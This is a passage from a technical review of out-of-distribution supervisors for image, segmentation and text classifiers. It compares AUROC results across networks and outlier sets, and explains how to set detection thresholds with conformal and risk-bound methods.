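The last column counts the outliers that the supervisor accepts even when it rejects 95% of inliers. For DenseNet, both AUROC and this count rose. This can happen because AUROC is an average over all pairs of an inlier and an outlier, so 49 outliers in 10,000 have almost no effect on it. Henriksson and colleagues think a low miss rate probably matters more than a high AUROC in a safety-critical system.

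They attribute the extra misses to overconfidence from overfitting and to the classes that the two datasets share. If shared classes are the main cause, the misses are less worrying, because a better network may be correctly classifying a Tiny ImageNet dog as a dog.

Three of the twelve published TPR05 values are exactly zero, although every AUROC is above 0.8. Two of the zeros are for OpenMax. This version of OpenMax rejects any input whose most probable class is "unknown", whatever the threshold. If more than 5% of inliers are rejected this way, no useful threshold has a false positive rate as low as 5%. The third zero is for a softmax supervisor, so it must have another cause.

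### Four networks and three kinds of outlier

In the second follow-up, Henriksson and colleagues trained VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two wide residual networks (WRN-28 and WRN-40), and saved 21 versions of each. They tested softmax, ODIN and OpenMax supervisors on Tiny ImageNet, SVHN house numbers and random noise.

The linear relationship between accuracy and AUROC held only for Tiny ImageNet. For house numbers, only the worst results improved steadily with accuracy, and noise showed no clear pattern. Among networks within a tenth of a percentage point of each other in accuracy, AUROC differed by up to 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. Poor tuning can't fully explain this variation, because the softmax supervisor has nothing to tune and its results varied too. The 10% and 20% figures mix different architectures and supervisors, so they overstate how much AUROC would vary if a single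 network were retrained.

The table compares the AUROC of ODIN and softmax on the most accurate version of each network.

| Network | Tiny ImageNet: ODIN | Tiny ImageNet: softmax | House numbers: ODIN | House numbers: softmax | Noise: ODIN | Noise: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87.4% | 86.7% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| VGG16 | 86.5% | 84.9% | 88.2% | 89.3% | 5.5% | 33.0% |
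| WRN-28 | 89.1% | 87.6% | 83.5% | 88.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| WRN-40 | 87.8% | 86.5% | 89.4% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 83.8% |

ODIN beats softmax on all four networks when the outliers come from Tiny ImageNet. It wins on only one network when the outliers are house numbers, and only on a different one when they are noise. Someone who tested only on Tiny ImageNet would have recommended ODIN with some confidence.

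VGG16's AUROC of 5.5% on noise is much worse than chance. The scores separate noise from photographs very well, but they rate the noise as more normal. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that the noise excites the network more strongly than its training images do. Their noise has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so if pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, about 60% of the noise values fall outside that range. This makes the noise closer than ordinary images to the setting of Hein and colleagues' theorem, in which inputs grow without limit. VGG16 didn't have this problem earlier in training, when its accuracy was between 85% and 92%.

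### What later studies add

Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 supervisors on their 56 ImageNet networks, using eight outlier sets. AUROC tended to rise with network accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network (a rank correlation of 0.38), and then to fall slightly (−0.08). Most of the less accurate networks had been trained on images altered to fool them, so the rise may reflect that training as much as accuracy. Still, the result fits the follow-ups fairly well, since they also suggest that supervisors work poorly on half-trained networks and that accuracy hardly predicts how well they work on good ones.

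The type of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC and the particular pairing of network and supervisor for 21%, far more than either the network or the supervisor alone. Several supervisors, including ReAct, did best or nearly best on the standard network, on which their inventors probably developed them.

Gram was among the most consistent detectors, losing only 1.7 percentage points on average when the training changed. But it was no better than chance at distinguishing inliers the networks misclassified from those they classified correctly, with an AUROC of 50.0%.

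In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), the energy score's AUROC ranges from 52.5% to 90.4% depending on the ImageNet network. Retraining the same network changes AUROC much less. Across five runs in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) that differed only in their random seed, accuracy stayed at about 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while the average outlier AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945.

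### Driving scenes from other places

The group later moved from small photographs to street scenes. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset mostly from German cities. These networks assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The supervisor computes the Mahalanobis distance from each pixel's output to the average output for its predicted class, and rejects pixels that are too far away. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction.

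The example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% at a coverage of at least 50%. The table gives each network's coverage at 15% risk.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe, validation set | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
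| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

In Karlsruhe, giving up some pixels to lower the risk works well for two of the networks. For example, rejecting 14% of the pixels cuts PSPNet's risk from 27% to 15%. On the American images, even the best network would need a risk limit of 28.6% to keep half of the pixels. PSPNet had the best score on Cityscapes, so a team choosing by that dataset would have picked it, even though it does worse than the ResNet version in Karlsruhe and much worse on A2D2.

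The 15% refers to risk, defined here as one minus the mean intersection over union, not to a share of pixels. For each class, intersection over union is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of pixels that belong to the class or received its label. The mean gives each of the 19 classes equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as the road, and rejecting a few badly labelled pixels can reduce the risk considerably.

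Some of the drop on new datasets comes from different cameras and labelling rules rather than from unfamiliar streets. The curves are also optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues took 60 thresholds from the range of distances within each image, which they call infeasible for online use, and averaged the results. A car would probably need a single threshold chosen beforehand. In several cases, a stricter threshold raised PSPNet's risk because the supervisor was discarding mostly correct pixels.

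### Setting a threshold from inliers

The simplest way to choose a threshold in advance uses only inliers. An engineer sets aside some inliers that played no part in training, computes their anomaly scores and picks a high quantile. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that gives guarantees without assuming any particular distribution of scores, makes the choice exact. With $n$ calibration inliers and a target false positive rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

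$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses this rule for a robot's safety filter. With 1,000 inliers and a target of 5%, $k$ is 951. A new inlier from the same source is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks in the combined list. It scores above the threshold only if it ranks in the top 50, so the chance of a false alarm is 50 in 1,001, or just under 5%.

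The twenty-input example has too few inliers for a 5% target. With 15 inliers, the formula sets the threshold at the 16th smallest inlier score, which doesn't exist. The lowest possible target is one in 16, or 6.25%, with the threshold at the highest inlier score, 0.90.

The guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, and an engineer has only one. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), the true false positive rate follows a Beta distribution if the scores are continuous:

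$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

When a threshold is set to reject 5% of inliers, the standard deviation of the actual rejection rate is 0.7 percentage points if the threshold is set from 1,000 inliers and 2.1 points if it is set from 100. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) gives a similar figure for a threshold set from 1,000 inliers to accept 96% of inliers, which will accept between 95% and 97% about nine times in ten.

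An engineer who needs a firm limit on the false positive rate can loosen the threshold slightly so that the detector rejects fewer inliers. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a threshold that keeps this rate below $\alpha$ with a chosen probability. For 1,000 inliers, a 5% limit and 90% certainty, the Beta distribution puts the threshold at the 960th smallest score instead of the 951st, and the false positive rate then averages 4.1%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) points out that published false positive rates need the same kind of correction, since researchers also estimate them from a finite set of inliers.

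Because the threshold depends only on the inliers, none of this limits the share of outliers that score above it and are accepted.

### Setting a threshold from a target risk

An engineer who cares about errors rather than false alarms can use labelled validation data to choose the loosest threshold at which the accepted inputs meet a target risk. The risk measured this way is usually too low, because the search favours thresholds that happened to have few errors in the sample. Jürgens and colleagues give this as their reason for using a statistical bound.

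Anyone setting a target also has to state which risk it limits. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, choose a threshold for networks that outline tumours on scans. Their formula limits the generalised risk. In their example, at most 5% of all scans may both pass the supervisor and have a poor outline, and at least 27% pass with a good one. If 27% pass with good outlines and 5% with poor ones, about 16% of the automated outlines are poor, although the paper gives the figure as fewer than 5%.

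Geifman and El-Yaniv's method adds a margin for chance. Suppose the network makes $k$ errors on the $m$ calibration inputs that the supervisor accepts. The upper limit $b$ on the true risk is the error rate at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 n \rceil}$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and $n$ is the number of calibration inputs. The division by $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ corrects for the method trying that many thresholds, any of which might look good by luck.

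When there are no errors, the equation is easy to solve by hand. For supervisor A's nine inputs without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence was 28%, but that assumes a single threshold fixed in advance. If the engineer found the threshold by a binary search over the twenty inputs, the method tries five thresholds, so each gets a 1% chance of error:

$$b = 1 - 0.01^{1/9} \approx 0.40$$

Zero errors in nine inputs therefore guarantees only that the risk is below 40%, which is the network's error rate without any supervisor.

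On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated with about 5,000 images and $\delta$ = 0.1%. For a target risk of 1%, their chosen threshold accepted about 3,911 images with 31 errors, or 0.79%. They report an upper limit of 0.99%, but the equation gives about 1.5%, or 1.3% without the correction for the search. If the true risk were 0.99%, a sample would have 31 errors or fewer about 12% of the time, so the confidence level for the published limit is about 88%, not 99.9%. Guaranteeing a risk of 1% at that coverage would allow only about 17 errors. The method is sound, but anyone using the published coverage should recompute the limit first.

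A guarantee can't make up for a weak network. In Jürgens and colleagues' molecule searches, the top answer was right only about 13% of the time, and the method could accept only a small part of the data.

### When the inputs in use are different

These guarantees assume that the calibration data and the inputs in use are exchangeable, meaning that it is impossible to tell from the data alone which came first. Consecutive video frames fit this assumption poorly. A thousand frames from ten drives carry much less information than a thousand images from separate drives, so the true margin of error is wider than the formulas give.

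The guarantee fails when new kinds of outlier appear, because the calibration data contained nothing like them. Suppose a supervisor accepts 80% of inliers, with a guaranteed risk of 1% on them. Then a new kind of outlier makes up 5% of the inputs, and the supervisor accepts 30% of these outliers. Out of 1,000 inputs, it accepts 760 inliers with about 8 errors, and 15 outliers that are all errors. The risk is now 2.9%, nearly three times the guaranteed limit. Including outliers in the calibration data helps only if the outliers met in deployment are of the same kinds and about as common.

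A false alarm limit set from inliers still holds when the outliers change, because it doesn't depend on them, but the supervisor may then detect none of the new outliers. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a clear example with text. They wanted a language model to reject requests outside its intended subject. The inliers were newsgroup posts, the development outliers were short questions, and the final test outliers came from a different dataset of sentence pairs. They set each threshold from inliers, aiming for about 5% false alarms.

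On the new outliers, a Mahalanobis supervisor had an AUROC of 0.84 but caught none of them in any of five runs. This can happen because outliers can score higher than most inliers and still fall below the highest-scoring 5%, where the threshold was set. A simple linear classifier had a lower AUROC, 0.75, but caught 40% of the outliers on average.

### Thresholds and settings chosen on the test set

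A tester who looked at the *SCOPE* test outliers first could easily find a Mahalanobis threshold that catches most of them, though with more false alarms. But an engineer wouldn't have seen those outliers before deployment.

Choosing settings can leak information in the same way. In the second follow-up, Henriksson and colleagues tried 168 combinations of temperature and pixel shift for ODIN and 50 settings for OpenMax. For each network they kept the combination with the best average AUROC, apparently over the same three outlier sets used for the final results. Softmax had no settings to choose, so the comparison favours ODIN and OpenMax, but ODIN still did worse than softmax on most networks when the outliers were house numbers or noise. In the first follow-up, they tuned OpenMax on a single epoch and reused those settings everywhere. That is closer to real use, although they picked the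 epochs in the main table by accuracy on the test set.

Single scores therefore need separate tuning and test data, just as paired scores do. The threshold also needs recalibrating whenever the network changes, because retraining shifts the scores. Tuning again on the same test set after a disappointing result turns that set into validation data.

### Intervals, repeated training and separate outlier sets

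The uncertainty from sampling the test images is the easiest to report, and its confidence interval is usually narrow for large tests. For the 2019 softmax supervisor's AUROC of 0.857, with 10,000 inliers and 10,000 outliers, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±0.005. At a chosen threshold, the false positive rate, the share of outliers caught and the selective risk each need a separate interval.

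These intervals don't account for how the result would vary if the network were retrained. The five runs in *Don't Collapse Your Features* have a mean AUROC of 0.934 and a standard deviation of 0.0085, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.011 for the mean. The highest and lowest runs differ by 0.024, so a team that trained only once could have published either value with a narrow interval around it.

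It is more useful to compare two supervisors by the difference between them on each trained network, because differences in how good the networks are then largely cancel out. In the second follow-up, ODIN led softmax on Tiny ImageNet by 0.7 to 1.6 points on all four networks, which is more convincing than its average lead of 1.3 points. On house numbers, ODIN ranged from 1.9 points ahead of softmax to 5.3 behind, so the average there means very little.

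Averaging over outlier sets hides even more. VGG16 with ODIN was decent on two of its three sets and confidently wrong on noise, but its mean AUROC of 60% suggests mediocre performance on all three. Averages also hide variation between runs. *DUO* (2026), which detects outliers with an image-generating model, reports a standard deviation over five seeds of 0.005 for its overall average, 0.017 with CIFAR-100 as the inliers, and 0.0004 with photographs of celebrities as the inliers. The last two figures still average over three outlier sets, so a reader can't tell which kind of outlier caused the instability.
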